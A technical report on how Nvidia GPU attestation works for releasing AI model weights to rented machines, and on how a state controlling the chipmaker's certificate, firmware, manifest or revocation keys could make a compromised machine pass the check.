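# GPU attestation and the problem of trusting the chipmaker's keys

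## Keys, certificates and the question of trusting the chipmaker

GPU attestation is a procedure in which a graphics processor, the kind of chip that trains and runs most large AI models, produces a signed statement about its identity, security settings and firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls it). Others can check that statement over a network. The procedure matters most to companies that want to run something valuable on a computer they do not control. For example, an AI developer may refuse to unlock a model's weights, the billions of learned numbers that make up the model, on a rented machine until the machine's GPUs pass the check.

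Nvidia, the largest designer of these chips, holds the keys that attestation depends on. It certifies each GPU, signs the firmware and publishes the list of firmware that a GPU should be running. A state that gained control of those keys, or of the company, might be able to make a machine pass attestation when it should fail.

### Signatures, certificates and measurements

A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder keeps the private key secret and gives the public key to anyone who wants it. To sign a message *m*, the holder feeds *m* and the private key into a signing algorithm, which returns a signature *s*. Anyone with the public key *pk* can compute Verify(*pk*, *m*, *s*), which returns "yes" only if *s* came from the matching private key and nobody has altered *m* since. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed these exact bytes, but not who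 that was, whether they had permission, or whether the message is true.

A public key is only a number, so a stranger needs some way to connect it with a particular device. A certificate, which is a short document signed by another party, makes that connection by containing both the public key and a description of its owner. *Attestation in the age of AI* (2026), an introduction from the industry standards body Trusted Computing Group, describes the usual arrangement, in which a device has a unique key pair built in and the vendor issues a certificate establishing that the key is authentic.

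Vendors usually keep their most important key, the root key, away from daily use. The root key signs a certificate for an intermediate key, which may sign a certificate for another, and the last of these signs the certificate of the individual device (Nvidia's chain has several levels). A checker follows the chain upwards, verifying each certificate with the key above it, until it reaches the vendor's root certificate. Because no key stands above the root, the checker must already have the root public key and have decided to trust it. An outsider who holds the root private key can build a chain for a GPU that does not exist, and every step of it will verify.

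An attestation report identifies the device and describes what it is running. The description uses a cryptographic hash, a function *H* that turns a file of any length into a short string of fixed length. Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different string, and nobody can feasibly find two files with the same string. A measurement is the hash of a piece of firmware or configuration. If the checker knows that the approved firmware *F* has the hash *H*(*F*), it can compare that value with the one in the report. A match doesn't show that the firmware is safe, because if *F* contains a backdoor, its correct measurement is still *H*(*F*).

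The component that takes the measurements also has to be measured. Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, in *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, describe a computer that starts in three layers. Code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then measures the operating system's kernel. No earlier layer can measure the read-only code, so an outside party has to vouch for it. They call such a component a root of trust. In a GPU, it consists of circuits and secrets that the manufacturer put there, and the whole check assumes these are trustworthy without being able to test them.

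### The roles in attestation, and who fills them

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) RATS document, RFC 9334, is the common reference for the field's vocabulary. Five of the roles it defines matter for a GPU.

| Role | Task | Who fills it for an Nvidia GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces evidence about its own state | The GPU |
| Endorser | Vouches for the attester's ability to produce sound evidence | Nvidia, which certifies the device's key |
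| Reference value provider | Supplies the values to compare the evidence with | Nvidia, through its signed reference manifests |
| Verifier | Appraises the evidence and issues a result | Nvidia's cloud service, or software that the weight owner runs |
| Relying party | Decides what to do on the strength of the result | The weight owner |

Nvidia offers three online services for attestation: the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS), which acts as verifier; a service that distributes the reference manifests; and a revocation service that reports whether a certificate is still valid. A customer who uses all three relies on Nvidia for the chip that produces the evidence, the certificate that authenticates it, the verifier that checks it and the reference values it is checked against.

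The architecture allows this. Birkholz and colleagues let one entity hold several roles, and one of their examples is a combined endorser and reference value provider. It is also practical, since the maker knows best what its firmware should look like. But several signatures from one organisation are not several independent checks. A weight owner who runs the verifier on its own computers changes only one row of the table, because the vendor still supplies the endorsement and the reference values.

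The same authors distinguish trust, which is a choice one party makes about another system, from trustworthiness, which is a quality of that system. Attestation can supply evidence of a GPU's trustworthiness, but only to someone who has already chosen to trust the vendor.

### Releasing a key to a rented machine

Suppose that a developer has trained a model and wants to run it on a cluster that it rents from a cloud company. The cloud company's administrators control the machines and could ordinarily read whatever is in their memory. Nvidia's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes a design for this situation, built around a server called a key broker. In simplified form it works as follows:

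1. The developer encrypts the weights and copies the encrypted file to the cluster. The decryption key stays in the key broker, outside the cluster.
2. The cluster starts the software that will run the model inside a protected virtual machine. A program in that virtual machine sends the broker a request for the key.
3. The broker replies with a nonce, an unpredictable number for one-time use. The program collects signed evidence that includes the nonce, so a recording of last month's evidence will not pass.
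4. A verifier checks the signatures, the certificate chain and the measurements, and sends the broker its result.
5. If the result satisfies the developer's policy, the broker sends the key into the protected memory, where the software decrypts the weights.

The last step matters most because the developer cannot undo it. Once the key has reached a machine that leaks, revoking a certificate does not retrieve the copy. In its study of how to protect model weights, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited a reported cost of $78 million in computing to train GPT-4, and an estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words) to run a model once someone has the weights. Both figures are old, but the gap between the cost of training a model and the cost of running it is why a single false report can be so expensive.

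Birkholz and colleagues list a very similar use for attestation, in which a device manufacturer wants to protect a machine-learning model inside the devices it sells, and the manufacturer's own service releases the key. The manufacturer both owns the model and makes the hardware, so it doesn't have to decide whether to trust the hardware's maker. A developer renting Nvidia GPUs does, because Nvidia is a separate company.

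The protected environment in the example is a confidential virtual machine. An ordinary virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one physical server can run many of them under a supervising program, the hypervisor, which can read all their memory. In a confidential virtual machine, the processor encrypts the memory and prevents the hypervisor and the host's operating system from accessing it. Nvidia pairs such a processor with a Hopper or Blackwell GPU and treats the cloud provider as untrusted. The company openly acknowledges that the operator can still switch the machine off and that the protection does not fix vulnerabilities in the application. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes the effect as separating the party that runs the chip, the party that secures it and the party that controls the data. The customer can therefore trust the cloud company less,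 but has to rely on the processor vendor.

Encryption also doesn't protect a model's weights while a GPU is computing with them. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard terms "plaintext" for readable content, "ciphertext" for its scrambled form, and "decryption" for turning ciphertext back into plaintext. A GPU has to multiply the actual weights, so it must hold them in plaintext. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Schneier calls them expensive and esoteric.

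The weights can therefore escape if a false report gets the key released to a machine with no protection, or if a true report gets it released to a genuine GPU that leaks.

### The adversary

Relying on the vendor is reasonable if the weight owner is worried about a dishonest cloud administrator, but it may not be if the attacker is stronger. RAND interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways to steal model weights, and defined five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by leading state groups, which the top cyber powers can each mount more than 100 times a year. Level 5 (SL5) should stop the handful of operations that the most capable states give top priority. RAND wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably take help from the national security community.

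RAND recommended confidential computing from SL4 upwards but judged it not ready for production in mid-2024. That judgement is now dated, as Nvidia publishes a reference architecture for confidential computing. RAND's SL5 recommendation of strong limits on hardware suppliers still applies. Under it, the organisation develops equipment itself or buys it from "an extremely reliable source". A developer that does not design its own chips has only the second option, and has to judge the vendor's reliability for itself.

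The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft from a non-profit task force that works with AI companies, explicitly requires AI accelerators (GPUs and similar chips) to support remote attestation and hold identity keys that the hardware protects, such as keys embedded during manufacturing. The accelerators must also accept only firmware that the manufacturer has signed. The draft describes the attacker as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of the public state of the art, who spend years on an operation with a budget of up to $1 billion. According to the draft, current products fall short. For instance, Blackwell's memory isolation depends on a protected environment in the computer's main processor, and commercial threat models exclude physical attacks.

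The draft covers the manufacturer itself in much less detail. Buyers are to test a sample of accelerators to check that attestation gives valid proofs and that the chip rejects unsigned firmware. A chip would pass both tests even if a foreign intelligence service had obtained its maker's signing keys. Thiergart and colleagues recognise that someone who modifies a chip during manufacturing can install a backdoor that bypasses every other mechanism. They propose anti-tamper measures by the chip providers, supplier assessments and physical inspection.

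For encrypted links between sites, the controls require two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a weakness in one supplier's product is not enough to expose the traffic. They set no comparable rule for the keys that certify accelerators, and none of them covers a state that has stolen or commandeered those keys. The document is version 0.1 and includes only measures with long lead times, so a later version may fill the gap.

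### Four forms of vendor compromise

A state can exploit a chipmaker's authority through theft, infiltration, legal compulsion or sabotage of the product. These methods differ in what the state gains and in what an honest chipmaker could do about them.

An attacker may steal a copy of a private key from the company, as has happened to other suppliers. RAND includes access to such secret material among its attack vectors. The damage depends on which key is stolen. With one GPU's key, the thief can impersonate that GPU. With a key that certifies devices, he can certify fake GPUs, and with a firmware-signing key, he can sign firmware that real GPUs accept. The vendor's staff may be honest, and once they discover the theft they can revoke certificates and issue new keys, though this is harder for keys already built into chips in the field.

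An insider with access to the certification process may not need to steal anything, because they can slip in an extra request and the company's own system will sign it. Birkholz and colleagues describe a vulnerability even in careful factories. If each chip generates its own key and the private half never leaves it, the factory must still deliver the public half to whoever certifies it, and an attacker who interferes with that delivery can get their own key endorsed. If the factory generates keys outside the chip and copies them in, those keys exist unencrypted at some point in the process. RAND lists bribery, extortion and placing candidates in jobs among the ways a state can gain an insider. However, insiders can normally do only what their jobs allow, and colleagues may notice an odd entry in the logs.

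A legal order removes those limits. A government with jurisdiction over the vendor can order it to sign something, and the company's authorised staff would do so by the normal procedure. Requiring two people to approve each signature gives little protection, because both would be following the same order. The order might also forbid the company to tell its customers. In its analysis, RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state is stealing in secret, but it warns that AI companies will find it much harder to secure their weights in countries whose intelligence services use state power on their own soil. The same reasoning seems to apply to a chipmaker.

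A state can also sabotage the design without touching the keys. It can have a flaw put into the circuits, or into the firmware before the vendor signs it, perhaps without anyone in management knowing. The attestation report can then be entirely accurate, since the GPU is the one in the certificate and runs the firmware on the list, even though the GPU leaks data. Replacing the keys does not help, and the only remedy is to find the flaw.

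The forms can overlap, since an insider may steal a key and an order may require a design change. In each case, the weight owner's key broker could receive a report that passes every check. What would a valid report still prove? Could keys held by the GPU's owner, or an authority shared by several organisations, prove more?

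## How Nvidia's GPU attestation works, according to its documentation

Nvidia's *Architecture Overview* of its attestation software describes three steps: collect evidence from the GPU, fetch the official "golden" measurements, and compare the two. This outline doesn't identify the keys and servers each step depends on. Nvidia's manuals give some of these details, and Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) worked out much of the rest in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*.

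A team at IBM Research and Ohio State University intercepted the attestation functions on a server with Nvidia H100 GPUs, followed the open-source parts of the software, and checked what they saw against Nvidia's patents. This section's description of the order of the steps, the five-certificate chain and the layout of the signed report comes from their work. They tested a single GPU attached to a single confidential virtual machine, so newer chips and larger systems may differ in detail.

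### From a fused secret to a signing key

Every H100 has a private key, called the device identity key, burned into fuses in its silicon during manufacturing. According to Gu and colleagues, each GPU has a different key, nobody can change it afterwards, and only one security processor inside the GPU can read it. The device identity key signs a certificate for a second key, which signs the attestation reports.

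That second key, the attestation key, comes into being as the GPU starts. The GPU mixes its fused secret *s* with measurements of the firmware *F* that it is loading. Gu and colleagues don't give the exact function, but in outline it is:

(*ak*, *AK*) = Derive(*s*, *H*(*F*))

Here *ak* is the private half of the attestation key and *AK* is the public half. The firmware's hash goes into the calculation, so the same GPU gets a different attestation key if it runs different firmware.

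Some of the GPU's firmware comes with Nvidia's driver, the program an operating system uses to control the GPU. The driver passes this firmware to the GPU at start-up, and a processor on the chip checks Nvidia's signature before running it. This check, called secure boot, limits the GPU to firmware that Nvidia has signed. Attestation adds a record of which signed firmware the GPU is running. This record matters because an old version may have a known flaw and still carry a valid signature.

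Public accounts conflict on which part of the chip produces the report. Gu and colleagues found one processor named in an Nvidia conference talk and a different one in the company's patents. They think the discrepancy doesn't affect security, because both processors are inside the part of the chip that a customer has to trust anyway.

### The nonce and the request

Nvidia's GPU attestation begins with a 32-byte nonce. Software in the confidential virtual machine passes the nonce to the driver, which sends it to the GPU with a request for signed measurements.

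The driver and the GPU communicate through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard that lets one component of a computer request another's certificates and signed measurements. The two components can also use it to agree on encryption keys. Gu and colleagues observed the driver and the GPU using SPDM during start-up to negotiate a master secret, from which they derived all the keys that protect later traffic between them.

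According to Nvidia's *Releases* page for its remote attestation service, the evidence a customer submits includes both the SPDM request and the response. The verifier therefore receives the nonce that was sent as well as the GPU's reply. A dishonest driver could drop or delay these messages, but it would have to forge the GPU's signature to alter the measurements, and an old report would have the wrong nonce.

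### Five certificates

Before checking any measurements, the verifier must confirm that the attestation key belongs to a real Nvidia GPU. Gu and colleagues found that the key's certificate chain has five certificates, which the verifier collects from two places.

| Certificate | What it vouches for | Whose key signs it | Where the verifier gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation | The attestation key | The GPU's device identity key | The GPU |
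| Device identity | The individual GPU | Nvidia's provisioner key | The GPU |
| Provisioner | The key that certifies individual GPUs | Nvidia's model key | The driver |
| Model | The provisioner's key | Nvidia's root key | The driver |
| Root | Itself | Nvidia's root key | The driver, but the verifier substitutes its own copy |

The substitution in the last row is necessary because anyone can make a root certificate. An attacker who controlled the driver could otherwise supply a complete chain ending in their own root, and every signature in it would verify. The verifier rejects such a chain because it uses its own copy of Nvidia's root.

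The local copy also comes from Nvidia. Nvidia's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* recommends reinstalling the company's attestation software if the root file is missing. Nvidia (2023) also lists the device root certificate on a separate website, so customers can compare the two copies to detect a tampered download. This would not help if Nvidia itself could not be trusted.

The verifier checks each signature up the certificate chain, starting from the device identity certificate. It also compares the firmware identifier in the GPU's certificate with the one in the attestation report, which ties the certified key to the firmware in the report. Nvidia's *GPU Claims*, which lists everything a finished verdict contains, includes this comparison.

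The verifier must then check whether Nvidia has revoked any of the certificates. It uses the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), sending each certificate's serial number to an Nvidia server and receiving a signed answer of "good", "revoked" or "unknown". The example response in Nvidia's *API Documentation* for this service is dated 11 September 2024 and was valid for one day. A separate Nvidia key, certified by another Nvidia key, signed the response, so the verifier relies on Nvidia for the status of Nvidia's own certificates.

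A verifier can put a fresh nonce in the status request, and Nvidia's list of claims includes a check that the response contains the same nonce. Without that check, someone who controlled the network could keep replaying an old "good" response until it expired.

Revocation is particularly important for the GPU's own certificate. Intel runs an attestation service that also covers Nvidia GPUs, and its sample result for two Blackwell chips shows device certificates that expire on 31 December 9999, the conventional date for "never" (Intel, 2026). If someone extracts a GPU's key, its certificate stays valid until Nvidia discovers the theft and revokes it.

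### The report and the manifests

Once the chain has passed, the verifier fetches the attestation report and checks its signature with the public half of the attestation key. Gu and colleagues describe two main parts of the report. The first is a block of data that identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the firmware stored on the graphics card. The second is a set of 64 measurement records, each containing the hash of a component or setting.

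To get the expected values, the verifier uses the two version numbers to request two reference integrity manifests (RIMs), one for the driver and one for the VBIOS, from Nvidia's RIM service. Nvidia's *Introduction* to that service explains that the company generates these files when it builds the driver and the VBIOS. They cover:

- fixed hardware settings and the hardware's state during start-up
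- the VBIOS and other firmware
- settings that can change while the GPU runs
- code that the driver loads onto the GPU's internal processors
- signed data whose format Nvidia does not disclose

Each manifest has its own signature and certificate chain. The verifier again supplies the root certificate locally, validates the chain and checks with Nvidia's server for revocation. It also confirms that the two manifests do not both use the same record number. If the server reports that a manifest's certificate is revoked, the customer can no longer use the corresponding driver or VBIOS and has to change to another version. This lets Nvidia retire vulnerable firmware even though the firmware's signature is still mathematically valid.

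The verifier checks that the value in each record of the report is one that the manifests allow for that record. If any value doesn't match, the verifier concludes that the GPU is not in the expected state. Since the manifests come from the same builds as the firmware, a match shows only that the GPU is running what Nvidia built.

The name "driver manifest" is misleading. In a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user described compiling and loading a modified version of Nvidia's kernel driver, the part that runs inside the operating system, and being surprised that attestation still passed. A reply explained that the GPU measures the firmware that the driver loads onto it, and that Nvidia's attestation "does not check the kernel driver directly". The altered driver ran on the main processor, where the GPU could not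 measure it.

This gap matters because the kernel driver negotiates the keys that protect traffic to the GPU. A malicious driver could leak those keys even if the GPU's attestation correctly showed good firmware. The weight owner therefore needs a second attestation, from the main processor, covering the virtual machine and the driver inside it. In Nvidia's current designs that processor comes from Intel or AMD, so the weight owner must also trust one of them.

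If all the checks succeed, the user can switch the GPU's confidential-computing mode to its ready state. The weight owner's protection depends on a separate step, in which the key broker decides whether to send the decryption key. An Nvidia developer blog post about Blackwell describes attestation as typically a one-time event at start-up. Attestation at start-up therefore can't detect a setting that someone changes later, unless the weight owner's policy requires a new report.

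### Who runs the verifier

By default, Nvidia runs the check itself, using the Nvidia Remote Attestation Service (NRAS). Yeluri, Yoon and colleagues explain in a joint post by Intel and Nvidia staff that NRAS accepts a report, fetches the manifests, queries the revocation service, compares the report with the manifests and returns a signed token with the result. The key broker then needs to check only the token.

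Nvidia labels the NRAS option "Most Secure" in the title of *Attestation using NRAS*. One argument for this label is that the check runs outside the customer's systems, which may be compromised. Nvidia's *Introduction* to NRAS also describes the service as running in a "secure, attested enclave in the cloud", a protected environment that can itself produce attestation evidence. The introduction does not explain how a customer could obtain or check that evidence.

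A customer who uses NRAS also adopts Nvidia's rules for what counts as a pass, and Nvidia can change them. For example, Nvidia gives the manifests of pre-release drivers the revocation status "certificate hold". Until December 2024, NRAS passed GPUs running these drivers by default. Since then, it has passed them only if the customer asks it to, so a report that passed under the old default could fail under the new one, even if nothing on the machine had changed.

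NRAS also gives Nvidia some information about its customers. According to its privacy notice, the company collects IP addresses and the unique identity of each GPU that uses the service, and deletes them when it no longer needs them to run the service, for security or for troubleshooting. Someone inside Nvidia might be able to use this data to learn which machines were about to receive valuable secrets.

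The alternative is Nvidia's local verifier, software that a customer runs on its own computer. Nvidia's *Attestation using Local Verifier* explains that the comparison happens locally, but the software still uses Nvidia's manifest and revocation services. The customer can set the addresses of both services. Nvidia's manual for the current software also lists an option to read manifests from a local disk, so a site could keep its own archive. Nvidia would still have signed the archived manifests, and archiving revocation responses would be of little use because they are valid for only a day.

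A customer who verifies locally cannot be misled by a false verdict from NRAS, can apply stricter rules, and can still start machines during an NRAS outage. An intruder who controlled only the NRAS token-signing key would gain nothing against this customer.

Intel Trust Authority, Intel's cloud attestation service, relies on NRAS to check Nvidia GPUs. It combines evidence from an Intel processor and up to eight Nvidia GPUs in one result. Intel describes itself and NRAS as "two independent verifiers", but Intel checks only the processor's evidence and forwards the GPU evidence to NRAS. When NRAS returns its token, Intel verifies the certificate behind it and includes Nvidia's findings in its own signed result. Intel's sample result names NRAS as the issuer of the GPU part. If NRAS is unavailable, Intel does not return a token at all.

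Intel can also check the GPU evidence itself, using a local verifier instead of NRAS. However, Intel states that this option still gets all its reference manifests and certificate status from Nvidia. Intel can therefore confirm to a weight owner that the GPU's report matches Nvidia's list, but the owner must still trust Nvidia that the list is right and that the GPU's certificate should exist.

Customers can depend on NRAS without deliberately choosing to. According to Nvidia's instructions for Trustee, an open-source key broker, a standard installation sends GPU evidence to NRAS by default.

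Nvidia also controls access to the services. It announced that, from 15 August 2025, NRAS, the RIM service and the revocation service would require a key from an Nvidia account. The key may not be strictly necessary in practice, as Intel still treats the NRAS key as optional in its June 2026 instructions, though it warns that users without one may face delays and disruption. Nvidia's licence lets companies use the services for development for free, but they must buy a commercial licence before offering them in a paid product.

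### The rest of the rack

A large model needs many GPUs, and data passes between them through other chips. The most important are NVSwitches, which connect GPUs over Nvidia's fast NVLink connections. Gu and colleagues report that the H100's multi-GPU mode leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted for speed, so the switches handle readable data. Nvidia's newer HGX B200 and B300 systems encrypt NVLink traffic among up to eight GPUs.

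Nvidia added switch attestation to NRAS in August 2024, initially as an early-access feature. Its list of GPU claims also has an optional entry for each GPU's physical connections to NVSwitches. A verifier can use this entry to compare the switches a GPU is connected to with those that have passed attestation.

Some systems also have an external root of trust, a separate chip that checks firmware before the GPU's own processors start. On the H100, this is a controller from another company, Microchip. When such a chip is present, both it and the GPU's read-only code authenticate the first firmware to run. Nvidia provides all its external root-of-trust chips with certificates that lead back to an Nvidia root, and does not support attestation certificates from anyone else (Nvidia, 2026), so using another company's chip does not add an independent certifier.

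Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes a longer chain, of six certificates, for BlueField-3, the company's processor for network traffic. The first three come with the BlueField software. Nvidia adds the fourth during production and keeps it in write-protected memory. The device generates the last two each time it starts, and these contain hashes of its hardware configuration, its first replaceable firmware and the firmware it runs afterwards. The device signs the measurements with the key for the sixth certificate. Unlike the external root-of-trust chips, BlueField-3 can also hold customer-supplied certificate chains in additional slots.

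Networking devices use a newer manifest format, CoRIM, with its own hierarchy of signing keys. Nvidia has a root key for manifests, a key for each product and a key that signs the manifest file. A verifier for a complete rack therefore has to keep several Nvidia roots, one family for devices and another for manifests.

The most specific information about where Nvidia keeps its signing keys concerns another part of the rack, the switch tray. It contains a trusted platform module (TPM), a standard security chip that can store keys and sign measurements. Nvidia (2026) describes four levels of keys for it:

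1. A root key, which an internal Nvidia service manages.
2. An intermediate key, which Nvidia stores at its headquarters.
3. Keys for provisioning facilities, which certify the individual devices. Nvidia writes that "multiple instances exist for each manufacturing facility".
4. The attestation key inside each TPM, which signs the reports.

The TPM's manufacturer certifies one more key, which proves possession of the TPM but does not sign reports. Nvidia's wording does not make clear whether each third-level key is kept at the factory or at Nvidia with a connection to the factory. In either case, several keys can certify new devices, and an attacker would need only one of them. Nvidia's *NDIS Platform Root Certificate* page lists four third-level certificates for one model of switch tray, numbered 01, 02, 10 and 17.

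Nvidia's TPM documentation covers only the switch tray. A GPU's chain also has a "provisioner" certificate just above the individual device's, but the documentation doesn't give the location or number of the GPU provisioner keys, so it doesn't show that Nvidia certifies GPUs in the same way.

### How the key gets into the GPU

Nvidia's blog post about Blackwell describes a private signing key that is fused into the GPU during manufacturing and that the GPU never exposes to software, firmware or the host system. Gu and colleagues describe the H100 similarly. Both descriptions cover only the finished chip, so they leave open the more basic question of who knew the key before it was fused.

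Nvidia's attestation manuals and its blog post don't specify how the key is made. The word "fused" fits both methods that Birkholz and colleagues describe, in which either the chip generates the key itself or factory equipment generates it and copies it into the chip. The documents also don't specify whether Nvidia keeps a copy or how it would prove to a customer that it had destroyed one.

If Nvidia or a contractor had a database of these keys, someone with access to it could impersonate existing GPUs without opening a chip. This matters a great deal to a weight owner who is worried about a state with access inside the vendor. These documents contain no evidence that such a database exists, but they don't rule it out. A company that needed an assurance would have to look for it in the certificate policies that Nvidia lists on its device identity service's website, or negotiate it in a contract.

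### Accelerators from AMD and Google

Switching from Nvidia to another supplier would not necessarily change this arrangement. AMD sells its Instinct accelerators to cloud companies much as Nvidia sells its GPUs. Where AMD is the only party that certifies a chip and signs its firmware, a weight owner has to ask the same questions about AMD.

Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) is a different case because Google both designs the chip and rents it out from its own data centres. Attestation could still help protect a customer from a rogue administrator or an outside intruder, but any evidence it gave about Google would depend on Google. A state that compelled the company would gain both the signing keys and physical access to the machines.

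### What the verdict depends on

The owner of the model weights can replace most of the steps that come after an Nvidia GPU's attestation evidence leaves the machine, but almost nothing that makes the evidence trustworthy.

| Input | Who signs, supplies or serves it | Can the customer replace it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nonce | The verifier or key broker | Yes |
| Device identity key | Nvidia's manufacturing process | No |
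| Attestation key and signed report | The GPU | No |
| Device certificate chain | Nvidia's provisioner, model and root keys | Nvidia documents no alternative for GPUs |
| Root certificates used by the verifier | Nvidia, with its attestation software | The customer can keep its own copy, but only Nvidia's root will match |
| GPU firmware | Nvidia | Only with another version that Nvidia has signed |
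| Driver and VBIOS manifests | Nvidia signs them and its RIM service distributes them | The customer can store copies or reject versions, but has no independent source of correct values |
| Revocation status | Nvidia's OCSP service | The customer can change the server address, but still needs an answer from a responder that Nvidia has certified |
| Verifier | NRAS, Intel Trust Authority or the customer | Yes |
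| Signed verdict | NRAS or Intel | Yes, by verifying locally |
| Evidence about the virtual machine and kernel driver | An Intel or AMD processor | The customer can choose between the two suppliers |
| Access to Nvidia's services | Nvidia, through accounts and licences | No |
| Rule for releasing the decryption key | The weight owner | Yes |

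## What a valid report proves, and what a state inside the vendor could fake

A verifier accepts a GPU's report when four conditions hold. Let *n* be the nonce, *m* the measurements in the report, *s* the signature and *AK* the public half of the attestation key:

1. A certificate chain connects *AK* to Nvidia's root certificate.
2. Verify(*AK*, (*n*, *m*), *s*) returns "yes".
3. Nvidia's signed manifests allow every value in *m*.
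4. Nvidia's revocation service reports every certificate as good.

If Nvidia is honest and nobody has stolen its keys, the weight owner can conclude that someone holding a key certified through Nvidia's chain signed *m* after the verifier chose *n*, and that Nvidia lists *m* as good. This is a weaker claim than "a genuine GPU is running safe firmware". To conclude that the signer was a GPU, the owner has to assume that the private key exists only inside one chip. To conclude that the GPU is running the firmware in the report, the owner also has to assume that the chip measures its firmware accurately.

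Papers that build on attestation often state these assumptions. *TrustMee* (Sadri Sinaki, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a design for checking evidence from many kinds of hardware, assumes that nobody can make the hardware sign false measurements and that the certificate system behind it is secure. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026), which describes running AI on strangers' machines, trusts Nvidia's attestation to report the true state of the device. Both designs defend against a dishonest operator, and the assumptions are reasonable for that purpose, but they rule out the case of a state inside the vendor.

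### What the report leaves open

Nvidia describes attestation as "independent confirmation that systems are authentic, unmodified, and operating as intended". The confirmation is independent of the cloud company that runs the machine, but not of Nvidia. Even when Nvidia is honest, it leaves several questions unanswered.

None of the four conditions concerns what the firmware does, and customers may not be able to examine it themselves. *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), an Nvidia white paper, says the company encrypted the firmware of an earlier GPU, the T4, to make it harder for attackers to search for vulnerabilities. Such encryption also makes it harder for customers to search for backdoors.

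A report also can't show that the silicon matches its design, or that the design is sound. Each AMD server processor, for example, derives its attestation keys from a secret seed that no software should be able to read. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a technical introduction to AMD's confidential virtual machines, describes how researchers used only software to extract that seed from one generation of chips. They combined a flaw in the start-up code with missing write protection on the fuses. With the seed, they could forge reports claiming any firmware version, even though the chips and their certificates were genuine.

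The report also doesn't show where the machine is or who has access to it. Nvidia's list of claims for a finished verdict includes the GPU's model, its identifier and whether debugging is switched on, but not location or custody. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) notes the same gap and proposes using network timing to reject false claims about location. Without such a check, a thief could move a GPU from a guarded data centre to a laboratory and its reports would still verify.

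Physical custody matters because attestation protects poorly against someone who can open the machine. According to Gu and colleagues, Nvidia's threat model excludes attacks that open the chip package and probe its internal connections. *PAL*M* (2026), a research design for proving facts about AI models, assumes that the H100 is trustworthy and excludes attacks that swap one GPU for another. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, concludes that customers still have to trust the cloud provider to keep physical attackers away from the hardware.

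### The vendor's powers, one at a time

A state that has compromised Nvidia may have only some of the company's powers. These powers differ in what they let the state fake, what other access they require and what evidence they leave behind.

A state with a key that certifies GPUs can fake a GPU entirely in software. It generates a device identity key, signs a certificate for it, and writes a program that answers attestation requests as an H100 would. The program must report good measurements, which the state can copy from Nvidia's manifests. An IETF wiki page describes how users can list and download every manifest from Nvidia's manifest service.

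This imaginary GPU is useless until the weight owner's software connects to it. The state therefore also needs access to the physical link or control of the host computer, where the hypervisor determines which devices a virtual machine can use. The new certificate is the main trace of the attack. If a thief made it, its serial number won't be in Nvidia's production records, but the revocation service will detect this only if it checks those records. A service that only looks for revoked numbers would return "good".

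A state that holds the firmware-signing key can sign firmware containing a backdoor, and secure boot on real GPUs will accept it. The state still needs a way to get that firmware onto the GPU. Gu and colleagues assume that an attacker on the host can replace the VBIOS, so an accomplice at the cloud provider might do that. The firmware that comes with the driver is harder to replace, because it is part of the image that the weight owner uses to start the virtual machine. The state could put the backdoored version into a driver release. It might also swap the file during start-up, since the driver loads it through memory that the host can alter.

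Malicious firmware changes the GPU's measurements, so attestation should fail unless a manifest lists the new values. But firmware that takes the measurements or signs the reports can report false measurements for everything that loads after it. It can't hide its own hash, which the GPU mixes into the attestation key. Nvidia's list of claims includes a check that the firmware identifier in the certificate matches the one in the report, but no check of that identifier against a manifest. If verifiers don't make that comparison elsewhere, such firmware could report a full set of good measurements without a new manifest.

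In either case, the firmware file has a valid signature. Anyone who captured it would have strong evidence that somebody had used Nvidia's key, even if encryption hid the code.

A state with the manifest-signing key can declare bad measurements good. This changes nothing on the GPU, so the state also needs firmware that produces those measurements. It may not have to write that firmware itself, because Nvidia has signed old versions that turned out to have flaws, and a new manifest could approve one of them again.

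The state could show the false manifest to a single customer. Like NRAS, the manifest service collects IP addresses and GPU identities, according to Nvidia's privacy notice, so someone controlling it could choose whom to deceive. Outsiders who regularly downloaded and compared the published manifests would never see a file that the service sent only once, to one address, so the victim would have the only copy. Nvidia's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, which stores manifests and revocation data on the customer's premises. A site that used the same stored manifest for a whole cluster would be harder to target one machine at a time, and would keep any false manifest as evidence.

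A state that controls the revocation service can keep a stolen key in use by reporting the key's certificate as good after Nvidia has tried to revoke it. A state that has only stolen the service's signing key must also intercept the customer's request. The false responses are signed and dated, so customers could compare them, but each one expires after a day and customers have little reason to keep it.

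The service could also falsely report that sound versions are unsafe. A state that had hidden a backdoor in the newest driver or VBIOS could revoke the manifests of older versions, and customers would then install the backdoor themselves in what looked like an ordinary security update.

Anyone who holds the key that signs NRAS verdicts can turn any result into a pass. For example, a GPU with debugging switched on would normally fail a weight owner's policy, but a forged token could report debugging as off. The attacker has to deliver the token to the key broker, either from inside NRAS or from the network between the two. Weight owners can detect the forgery later only if they have kept the GPU's original evidence and check it with a local verifier, which will reach a different result.

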